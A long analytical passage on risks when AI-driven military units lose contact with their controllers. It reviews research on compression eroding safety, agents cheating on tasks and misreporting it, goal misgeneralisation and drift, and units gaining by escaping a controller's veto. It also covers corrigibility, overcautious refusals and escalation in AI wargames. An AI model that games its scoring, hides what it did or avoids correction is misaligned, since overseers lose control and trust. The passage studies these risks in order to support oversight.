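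*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three compressed models on BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The more the models were compressed, the more new stereotypes appeared. At 3 bits, between 6 and 21% of the questions that had shown no bias at full precision drew measurably stereotyped answers. The rate of "unknown" answers fell by 17.4%. This drop is more worrying for a field unit, because a drone that can't tell whether a lorry is military should report that it can't tell, and compression may make it more likely to guess.

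A model also keeps a working memory, called the KV cache, of the text it has processed, and this memory grows over a long task. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers compressed this memory in eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,894 prompts. Safety behaviour broke down suddenly, at a different point for each model, and no single setting was safe for all of them. One of the Qwen models began to fail at 6 bits, while a Gemma model did not fail until 2 bits.

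These failures did not show up in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. An engineer who checked only perplexity would have approved a model that no longer refused harmful requests. The remedy depends on the model's internal structure. Some models need a few layers left at full precision, while others need finer-grained compression or more bits.

However, compression does not always weaken safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, and notes that compression can also make a model refuse more often. Too much refusal would also be a fault in a field unit. For example, a medical drone might refuse to deliver morphine because the order mentions a narcotic.

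*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews past studies on compressing finished models and calls their findings inconclusive. It reports that safety varies more between compression methods in smaller models than in larger ones, which is a concern for machines that can only carry small models. Most of the studies tested models only in English.

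The review finds clearer evidence that safety tends to weaken under "quantization-aware training", in which developers train a model while simulating the compression it will later undergo. Yet *Quantization Undoes Alignment* recommends a similar method as a remedy, with the simulated compression added during safety training itself. Both could be right, because a model might keep whichever behaviour it is trained on under simulated compression, but the remedy needs testing before anyone relies on it.

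According to the same review, retraining a model, or *fine-tuning* it, can also weaken its safety even when the new training material is harmless. *Q-realign* (2026) traces the damage to blurred internal distinctions that the model's safety behaviour depends on. Adjusting the compression settings layer by layer sharpened those distinctions again. Repairing a model with 7 billion parameters took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

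The repair takes encouragingly few resources, and it shows that the same compression step can harm safety or improve it. But it restores the safety behaviour of a civilian model. An armed force would need a model that accepts lawful attacks and refuses unlawful ones, and restoring a chatbot's old refusals would not achieve that.

Developers can also make a small model by *distillation*, which means training it to imitate a larger model's answers. A unit distilled from the controller would learn to copy its answers in the situations the training examples covered. Matching those answers would not prove that the unit had learned the controller's reasons for them, which it would need in situations the examples left out.

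All these experiments used written questions and requests, so their results can't be used to predict how often a drone running a compressed model would misbehave. Some of the changes they found are closer to error than to misalignment. For example, a model that guesses when it should answer "unknown" has become worse at judging evidence. A model that understands a harmful request but now complies with it is closer to misaligned. In either case, tests of the controller's model or of the uncompressed original are weak evidence of how the unit will behave, so engineers need to test the exact version that will fly.

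### How much one developer's models can differ

Recent tests of cheating suggest that a force may not avoid the problem by buying the controller and the field units' models from the same developer. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker records how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

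In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A field unit could fail in much the same way by completing its own task at another unit's expense.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a controller cheated at Neon's rate and its field units at Flash's, the units would cheat nearly eight times as often. These are not models for drones, but the comparison shows that we can predict little about how a particular model behaves from who developed it.

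Besides differing in size, Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and was presumably trained differently. Other developers' models cheated at much more similar rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). So a smaller or cheaper model isn't necessarily less honest.

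*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, how much a model cheated was unrelated to how capable it was, and the institute's researchers suspect that training methods are to blame. Models often failed to acknowledge that they had cheated, and when a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. Commanders who were out of contact with a unit depend on its later report, so a unit that cheats without recognising it as cheating is especially hard to supervise.

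Cheating on office tasks may also be a sign of more serious misalignment. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour. Armed forces therefore have a reason to care how a field unit's model got its scores in training, even if the cheating looks trivial.

### When the subtask becomes the goal

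A controller divides a mission into parts, and each unit trains and works on its own part. The unit may come to pursue that part for its own sake, even when doing so no longer helps the mission. This is a separate problem from incomplete orders, because even a perfectly written order will not help if the unit has learned to pursue something else.

Researchers call one version of this *goal misgeneralisation*. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training, then competently pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small neural networks that learned to play arcade-style games by trial and error.

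In one game, CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two it had learned.

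Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. A drone whose training images showed enemy lorries only in green could have the same ambiguity, and nobody would know whether it had learned the colour or the shape until it encountered something like a green tractor.

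The game closest to a military subtask is Keys and Chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the extra keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, pursuing keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests.

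A supply robot trained in exercises where ammunition was always scarce might learn to load every available box before setting off, which would be a good habit in those exercises. In a real operation with a full depot, it might keep loading competently while the soldiers at the front ran out. A controller could tell it to leave, but if the link was down, the robot would keep loading.

According to Langosco and colleagues, such failures require training varied enough to teach real skill and a substitute goal that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, but failure also depends on whether the model and its training method favour the substitute. The substitute is often easier to learn because it is simpler or occurs more frequently than the final reward. For example, a robot that loads boxes all day and delivers them once in the evening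 gets far more practice at loading.

More varied training helps, though not by a predictable amount. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Trainers also can't vary conditions they haven't thought of, and the supply robot's trainers may never have thought of a full depot.

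A better planner may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts a system that becomes incompetent in new conditions with one that competently pursues the wrong goal. A system that gets better at predicting the results of its actions will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but it will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively. After a failed mission, an armed force should therefore find out which kind of failure it had before installing a more capable onboard model.

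Later work tested language-model agents, which receive their goal in words. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in such agents, examined what happens after an agent has pursued a different goal for a time as a step towards its main one. The agent may keep pursuing the intermediate goal, which the evaluation counts as one form of drift. Stating the purpose in the order may therefore protect against a substitute goal at launch but become less effective as the mission goes on.

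### Unfamiliar conditions and long missions

Losing the link is an unfamiliar condition for a unit that did most of its training with the link working. It also tends to happen when other conditions are changing. The enemy may also be jamming satellite positioning, smoke may cover the road, and the unit may be somewhere its planners did not expect.

A machine in an unfamiliar situation could ask an expert for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studied this in CoinRun, with agents that could ask when conditions looked abnormal. A cut-off unit has no expert to ask, but it could use the same warning signs to stop or fall back on a simpler task. This works only if the unit notices that something is wrong, and an agent with the wrong goal may not, because it is succeeding by its own measure.

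Commanders could reduce the risk by cutting the link at random during training and exercises. The CoinRun result suggests that doing this in even a small share of runs might help, although a battlefield is far more varied than an arcade game. These runs would also show how the unit behaves without the controller's corrections.

An agent can also drift from its goal over time. In the 2025 evaluation of goal drift, each agent received a goal at the start and then worked through more than 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel, while other goals competed for its attention. Every agent tested drifted further from its goal in long tasks that required it to adapt and put it under pressure. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns in the recent text as that text grows longer, so an agent may keep doing something partly because it has already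 been doing it for hours.

Newer agents drift less from their assigned goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent models in charge of trades for a fictional hedge fund, with instructions to maximise profit. They mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a record of work by a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

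This could affect a military controller when contact returns. A field unit with a small model might drift from its original goal during six hours alone, then send back its log. If the controller's larger model continued from that log, it could adopt the unit's mistaken goal along with its observations. The experiment involved only simulated trading, so the size of this risk in a military system is unknown. A simple precaution is to have the controller start again from the original order and use the log only as evidence of what happened, not as a guide to what to do next.

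Holding steadily to a goal is valuable in a unit with the right goal, but it makes the harm last longer if the goal is wrong or the order has gone stale, as Hiroo Onoda's did. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that present agents' inability to hold a goal for long also limits how far they can carry out a deceptive plan.

### What a unit can gain by losing contact

So far the unit has been indifferent to whether anyone can reach it, but it may also gain from being out of contact. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. The robot aims only to benefit the person but is unsure what would do so.

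Suppose a field unit is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its commander and a 40% chance of being worth −20. An aligned unit's score is whatever the action is worth to the commander. Without contact, acting would score 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the unit does better to hold back and score 0. If it can ask a controller that always judges correctly, the controller approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, for an average score of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Contact raises the unit's score from 0 to 6, so the unit has an incentive to keep the link working.

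Suppose training gave a different unit 10 points for every action it completed, whether or not the action was good. In contact, the unit completes only the 60% of its proposed actions that the controller approves, so it averages 6 points per proposed action. Out of contact, it completes all of them and averages 10.

| Unit | Its score in contact | Its score out of contact | Value to commander in contact | Value to commander out of contact |
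|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Earns 10 for every action | 6 | 10 | 6 | −2 |

While the link works, the two units propose the same actions, receive the same answers and earn the same score, so no test with a working link could distinguish them. When the link fails, one unit holds back, and the other does harm on average while its own score goes up.

The second unit gains 4 points by losing contact, so it would score higher by taking any detour that leads somewhere without a signal and loses it less than 4 points. It could learn to do this without understanding what the controller is for. If its training runs through a deep valley happened to earn 10 points and its runs over open ground earned 6, trial-and-error learning would strengthen the habit of choosing valleys, and its route might look like sensible caution.

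Locks on dangerous actions remove this incentive. If the unit's hardware blocks any action that lacks fresh approval, the unit scores 0 out of contact and 6 in contact, so even the badly trained unit does better by staying in contact. This is another reason to require fresh approval before any use of force. Locks don't help with steering or searching, which a unit must be free to do alone.

The aligned unit's reason to stay in contact also depends on the quality of the controller's judgement. If the controller misjudges good and bad actions with the same probability *e*, oversight is worth 6 − 14*e* to the unit. This value is 4.6 at an error rate of 10% and falls to zero at about 43%.

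A more confident unit has less to gain from asking its controller. If it believes that 95% of its actions are good, it expects 8.5 from acting alone and 8.45 from asking a controller that errs 10% of the time. By that estimate, it does slightly better by not asking, even though its goals are the same as its commander's. If its confidence is justified, the commander loses nothing. But if only 60% of its actions are good, acting alone yields −2, while asking would yield 4.6.

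Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in general. A robot that is unsure what people want gains from letting a competent person stop it, while a robot that is certain will let the person stop it only if that person never errs. They don't think a robot should always defer, and give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later analysis, also concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows that they can be irrational.

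A unit that avoids an order is therefore not necessarily misaligned. In the file-deleting example from Garber and colleagues, even a well-meaning assistant did best by sometimes acting without asking. An investigator would have to establish what information the unit had and whether its choice served the mission or only raised its score.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

A well-known story involves the same incentive. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that was learning in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It scored points for each site it destroyed, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. In his account, the drone therefore killed the operator, and when the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator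 used to stop it from attacking.

None of this happened, even in simulation. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* reports that Hamilton soon said he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment."

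The story illustrates incentives correctly, but because the drone was imaginary, it is not evidence about what any real drone has done. The drone scored points for destroying a site whether or not the operator approved, just as the badly trained unit in the calculation scored 10 for every action. Penalising it for killing the operator blocked one way of escaping the veto but left the reward for escaping it. If the drone had scored only for approved attacks, it would have gained nothing by destroying the tower.

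Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop doubted that events could have happened as Hamilton described. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought they could not have. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that systems trained by reward often surprise people by taking instructions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost.

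Given Scharre's point, the attack on the tower is the least likely part of the story. To learn it, a drone would have needed a simulator that included the tower, let the drone attack it, and cut off the operator's orders when the tower fell. A drone could much more easily learn to fly where reception is poor, because every realistic simulator has hills, which can block radio signals.

Outside the military, AI agents have sometimes worked against the people overseeing them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of those cases had elements of both overreach and deception.

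### Keeping subordinate machines correctable

A controller that accepts correction does not automatically pass this quality on to its units. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. It should also not deceive them, should repair, or at least report, broken safety measures, and should preserve people's ability to correct it as it adds new parts. It may therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

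A military controller may write its machines' instructions, choose their settings or load their software, although "create" may seem too strong a word for this because people built most of the machines. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, words the requirement more broadly, so that a corrigible agent keeps the whole system correctable when it builds subordinate agents or hands part of its thinking to outside systems. A controller that leaves a drone to interpret its orders is handing part of its thinking to an outside system.

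Soares and colleagues show how a controller could meet the narrower standard but fail this one. One proposed way to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown is to make it indifferent to being switched off. Its designers add a bonus that exactly offsets whatever it would lose, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

Suppose such a system is running a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop too when someone presses the off switch, but it will not do so if this takes any extra effort. The bonus cancels out whatever the system would lose if the machines kept running after a shutdown, but does not make up for the extra effort.

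A spare receiver that listens for a recall adds weight and uses power. Suppose that leaving it off a boat raises the expected value of the mission by 1, and that a boat which ignores a recall would do 1,000 worth of harm. An indifferent controller leaves the receiver out. The controller itself still switches off when told to, so a test of its own off switch would not reveal that the boat ignores recalls.

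Soares and colleagues do not want a system to put correctability above everything else either, because it might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also note that shutting down safely is hard to define. Heavy machinery that halts at once may endanger people nearby, and so may a drone that stops its motors above a road. For armed forces, it is simpler to have people fix the recall equipment and stopping procedure in each unit's design, as they would its brakes, and let the controller optimise everything else.

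*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to change the incentive. The designer first works out the value each action would have under the agent's original goal if the agent could reject any correction without penalty. The agent receives that value for the action whether or not it accepts corrections, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. With a bonus of 0.1, the badly trained unit described earlier would receive 10 for its usual action if it rejected corrections and 10.1 if it accepted them. In an extended version, the agent also has to pass this acceptance of corrections on to any agents it creates. In two experiments in simple grid worlds, agents learned such goals.

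The method rewards the agent for accepting corrections that arrive, but Hudson acknowledges that it does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking them if it loses nothing by doing so. The people who build the correction channel must therefore ensure that the agent loses something by disrupting it. This gap is serious for a field unit. Two routes may be equally short, one in the open and one behind a ridge, and the method gives the unit no reason to prefer the one where a recall can reach it. A designer could add such a reason, for example by making the unit choose the route with better reception whenever the mission allows.

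Even a unit that is willing to be corrected cannot be corrected while its link is down. A corrigible system is supposed to repair broken safety measures, so a field unit should take easy opportunities to restore contact, such as climbing briefly above a hill when it is not under radio silence. Commanders can measure this in exercises. A unit that repeatedly passes up easy chances to reconnect deserves investigation, regardless of its mission results.

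### Simple weapons and machines that plan

One might object that a weapon has no goal that could differ from its user's. A guided missile, for example, steers towards a heat source or a stored position. It can miss or hit the wrong thing, but on this view, better sensors and testing are all that a field unit needs.

The objection is right for many present weapons. Soares and colleagues themselves say that it is easy to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button. In their view, trouble starts only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options like disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. Missiles and drones that follow waypoints don't consider such options.

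But a unit can acquire the wrong goal well below that level. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments were small networks that turned a picture of the game into a move. They could not read an order or reason about an off switch. They still avoided obstacles skilfully while heading to the wrong place, and better vision would not have corrected their destination.

| Onboard software | What it decides | What can go wrong |
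|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as returning to base | Nothing beyond the rules | Errors, and rules that don't suit the situation |
| Homing on a target that a person marked | How to steer | Mostly errors, though it may have learned to recognise the wrong feature |
| A trained network that chooses a series of actions | Route, order of tasks, when to stop | Competent pursuit of a substitute goal; habits that happen to avoid oversight |
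| A planner that predicts results, including its controller's reactions | Whether to stay in reach, as well as route and tasks | Deliberate avoidance of correction |

The objection no longer holds once the onboard software chooses its own series of actions to reach a result. Such software can be skilled at pursuing the wrong goal, and making it more skilled may not correct the goal. To resist its controller deliberately, the software must also predict what the controller will do and how its own actions would change that.

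The line between a mistake and a wrong goal is blurred for machines that recognise targets. A homing drone that has learned to look for a colour instead of the type of vehicle its makers intended could count as either, and Langosco and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate in systems that only classify images. Commanders can leave the question open because a person chose the target and the flight lasts seconds, so the drone has little freedom to act on what it has learned.

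Scout AI's onboard models are designed to take an instruction in words and work out the actions themselves, so a unit running them could be misaligned even under a sound controller. A software update could give an existing drone this ability without any change to the airframe, and a safety review of the original drone would not cover the updated one.

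## When many units are cut off at once

If a software update gives one drone the wrong goal, every other drone of that type probably gets it too. In a fleet, units that work well alone may also collide, do the same job twice or provoke one another. The controller normally sorts out such conflicts, but it can't when an enemy cuts off the whole fleet.

### Errors that units share

If 1,000 field units lose contact and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error, such as crossing a border, the expected number of errors is ten. That holds whether the units err independently or all for the same reason, but the actual number is likely to be further from ten if the errors share a cause.

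If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The commander will usually see between 4 and 16 errors, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If all the errors have a single cause, such as a fault in shared software, there is a 99% chance that no unit errs and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

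Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the correlation between any two units' errors, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999*r*))

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a test of a few machines, but it raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

A commander can make up for independent errors by sending a few spare units, but spares don't help if every unit fails together. The harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. Estonia has coped with 39 stray drones over 12 days, but a thousand crossing its border in one hour could look like an invasion.

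Units with different software can still fail together, because they may share a map, an outdated order or a false satellite signal. Conversely, copies of one AI model don't always act alike. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in nuclear-policy scenarios, repeating each prompt five times with the options in random order. On prompts about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time.

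This variation can hide a bias that every copy shares. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes a hundred weighings of the same steak precise but wrong. Similarly, a thousand test runs of one model measure how that model behaves, but testers can find its bias only by comparing it with something else.

### Agreeing without reliable messages

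Two generals on opposite sides of a valley can defeat the enemy between them only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing the message arrived. The second sends back a receipt but can't be sure it arrived, so the first has to acknowledge it, and so on.

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no number of receipts solves this two-generals problem. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The plan must work even if the enemy captures the last messenger, so both generals must attack whether or not the last message arrives. Leaving that message out would therefore give a shorter exchange that still works, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

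Automatic receipts would help a field unit tell whether its controller's silence means consent or a dead radio. But they have the same limit, because whichever side sends the last message can't know that it arrived.

The proof rules out certainty, but units can still coordinate well enough in practice. If a link loses half of all messages at random, sending an order ten times leaves only about a one in a thousand chance that none gets through. But repetition doesn't help against a jammer that blocks every message for an hour. The generals could instead agree to attack at dawn before they separate. They would then need no messages, but neither could safely call off the attack. It is therefore best to plan joint tasks so that a unit does little harm if it acts alone. For example, if two boats agree on a meeting place and one doesn't come, the other loses only the time it spent on the trip.

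Someone also has to work out in advance what each unit should do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies how hard this is. In its model, several machines share one goal, but each acts only on its own observations. The planner decides beforehand what each machine will do after every possible series of observations.

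The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with each added step or machine. Suppose a machine chooses between two actions at each step and makes one of two observations after each action. Over five steps, its plan must cover 31 situations, so there are about 2 billion possible plans. Two machines have nearly 5 billion billion joint plans. With a sixth step, the number of joint plans has 38 digits.

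A planner for one machine can avoid searching through every plan by reducing the machine's observations to an estimate of the state of the world. With two machines, the plan for each must also allow for what the other may have observed and how it will respond. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, for two or more machines, no method can always find the best plan in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time probably grows about as fast as the number of plans in the example. With three or more machines, this is true even if their combined observations would reveal the full state of the world, so the difficulty can come entirely from dividing the information among them.

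The proof is about finding the best possible plan in the worst case, so a controller may still find a good one. Planners can make the problem much easier by giving each unit its own area, so that the units rarely affect one another. But even a very capable controller can't generally compute the best instructions for a large fleet before losing contact with it. Faster computers help little, because each extra step in a plan roughly squares the number of possible plans.

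### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified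 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board said the battery was operating autonomously, meaning apart from its battalion headquarters. People still decided whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked a full picture of the airspace. The board thought that having one would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

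Automatic identification also failed. The Tornado carried a device that should have answered the battery's radio queries with a coded reply, but it had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The battery could send one type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a second. The board thought that poor communications might have made those codes harder to obtain, and it counted their absence as a contributory factor. However, a device without power might not have answered the second type of query either.

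The Tornado was following published return procedures, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A US investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had also followed their procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both crews were pursuing goals their commanders shared. The sensible limit of letting a cut-off unit fire only at incoming missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

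### Escalation that nobody chose

Opposing forces can also misread each other. In a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, players signalled resolve by choosing how autonomous to make their systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals meant to calm a conflict.

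This kind of signalling would be more dangerous with an unreliable link, because a commander who makes a fleet more autonomous as a warning can't withdraw the warning if the next order doesn't get through. But RAND's evidence comes from one exploratory game. The game shows one way escalation could start, and it can't be used to estimate how often it would. RAND called for more games.

In more recent games, AI models have played the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models. The software occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the accident, so its opponent couldn't distinguish it from a deliberate move. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. After any move at the nuclear level, including threats, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any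 of the eight available concessions.

If two opposing fleets lose contact with their controllers, one may mistake the other's navigation error for an attack. The controllers might know it was an error but be unable to tell the machines.

Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. Payne rated moves on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The two sets of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Permissions that expire also create deadlines, so designers should test whether units act more rashly as expiry approaches.

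League and Dawson found less escalation than Payne did in their games between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war in two versions. In a third, one side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

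A field unit needs a clear purpose to be useful out of contact, but if the explicit objective caused the escalation in these games, a one-sided purpose could make the unit more likely to escalate. In that case, its orders should describe the outcomes the commander wants to avoid as clearly as the goal. However, the games were about national leaders deciding on nuclear war, so they are weak evidence of how patrol boats or supply drones would behave.

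### Whether groups of AI agents behave worse

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared single AI agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten tasks required business plans and drew on US agencies' actions against companies. The other two required software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals on average but lower on ethics. For the business plans, the ethics score measured how well they fitted the principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

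In one task, a bank wanted to make more profit from consumer loans. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, a single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap between them and the teams on the business plans. People who rated 74 of the plans also found the teams' plans less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' plans.

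Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' records. When a manager agent split up a task, agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore ethical limits that weren't in their instructions. The agents also failed to coordinate. Some raised concerns by email, but others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In the software teams, agents that were supposed to review each other's work often just ran the existing tests and approved it. One approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

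The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. The gap stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The two GPT models tested mostly showed no gap, but one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, explains why control over a group also matters. It distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. Each organisation has less control in the second kind than in the first, and less still in the third. An armed force's own fleet appears to be the first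 kind, but the force can't exercise its formal control during a communications failure. The Tornado and the Patriot were closer to the second kind, since they belonged to two countries' forces working under agreed procedures.

Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to agents built on language models, and the Anthropic experiments used office work, so neither is a basis for predicting how often a group of drones would misbehave. The finding about divided tasks is the most relevant, because a military controller also splits missions into parts. If it leaves a limit out of one unit's order, that unit may break it even though the controller respects it. The findings about email are less relevant to machines that can't communicate at all, but a unit that notices a problem may also be unable to warn the others.

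Evidence about physical fleets is thinner. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 47 experts on civilian drones. They warn that tests of single vehicles can't predict every failure of a fleet, and that coordination software that works in simulation may make real vehicles oscillate or block one another. If many drones need to recharge at once, they could also overload their docking stations, causing one mission after another to fail. These are expert judgements, not experimental results, but like the office tests, they support testing the whole group as well as each unit. For a military fleet, some of those tests should be run with the communication links cut.

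### Varied models, cross-checks and smaller groups

One remedy for shared errors is to run different AI models on different units. Suppose a commander divides 1,000 units equally among several models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault that disables all its units.

| Number of models | Units lost if one model fails | Chance that at least one model fails | Chance of losing every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
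| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 4% | 1 in 100 million |

The expected loss is ten units in every row. Using more models makes some loss more likely but makes total failure very unlikely.

If the force uses several models, it has to test, secure and update each one, and the extra models may be worse. If the best of four models has a 1% chance of failure and the other three each have a 3% chance, splitting 1,000 units evenly among the four instead of using only the best raises the expected loss from 10 units to 25. Units may also be less able to predict how the others will act when the link is down.

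Different models can also share a bias. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers, but no pair did on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons comparison used fewer scenarios, so it may have missed small differences. Even on escalation, seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. A force would therefore need to check that its models differ on the decisions its units will face. Using different models also gives little protection against false satellite signals if every unit relies on the same satellites, so varied sensors may be more useful there.

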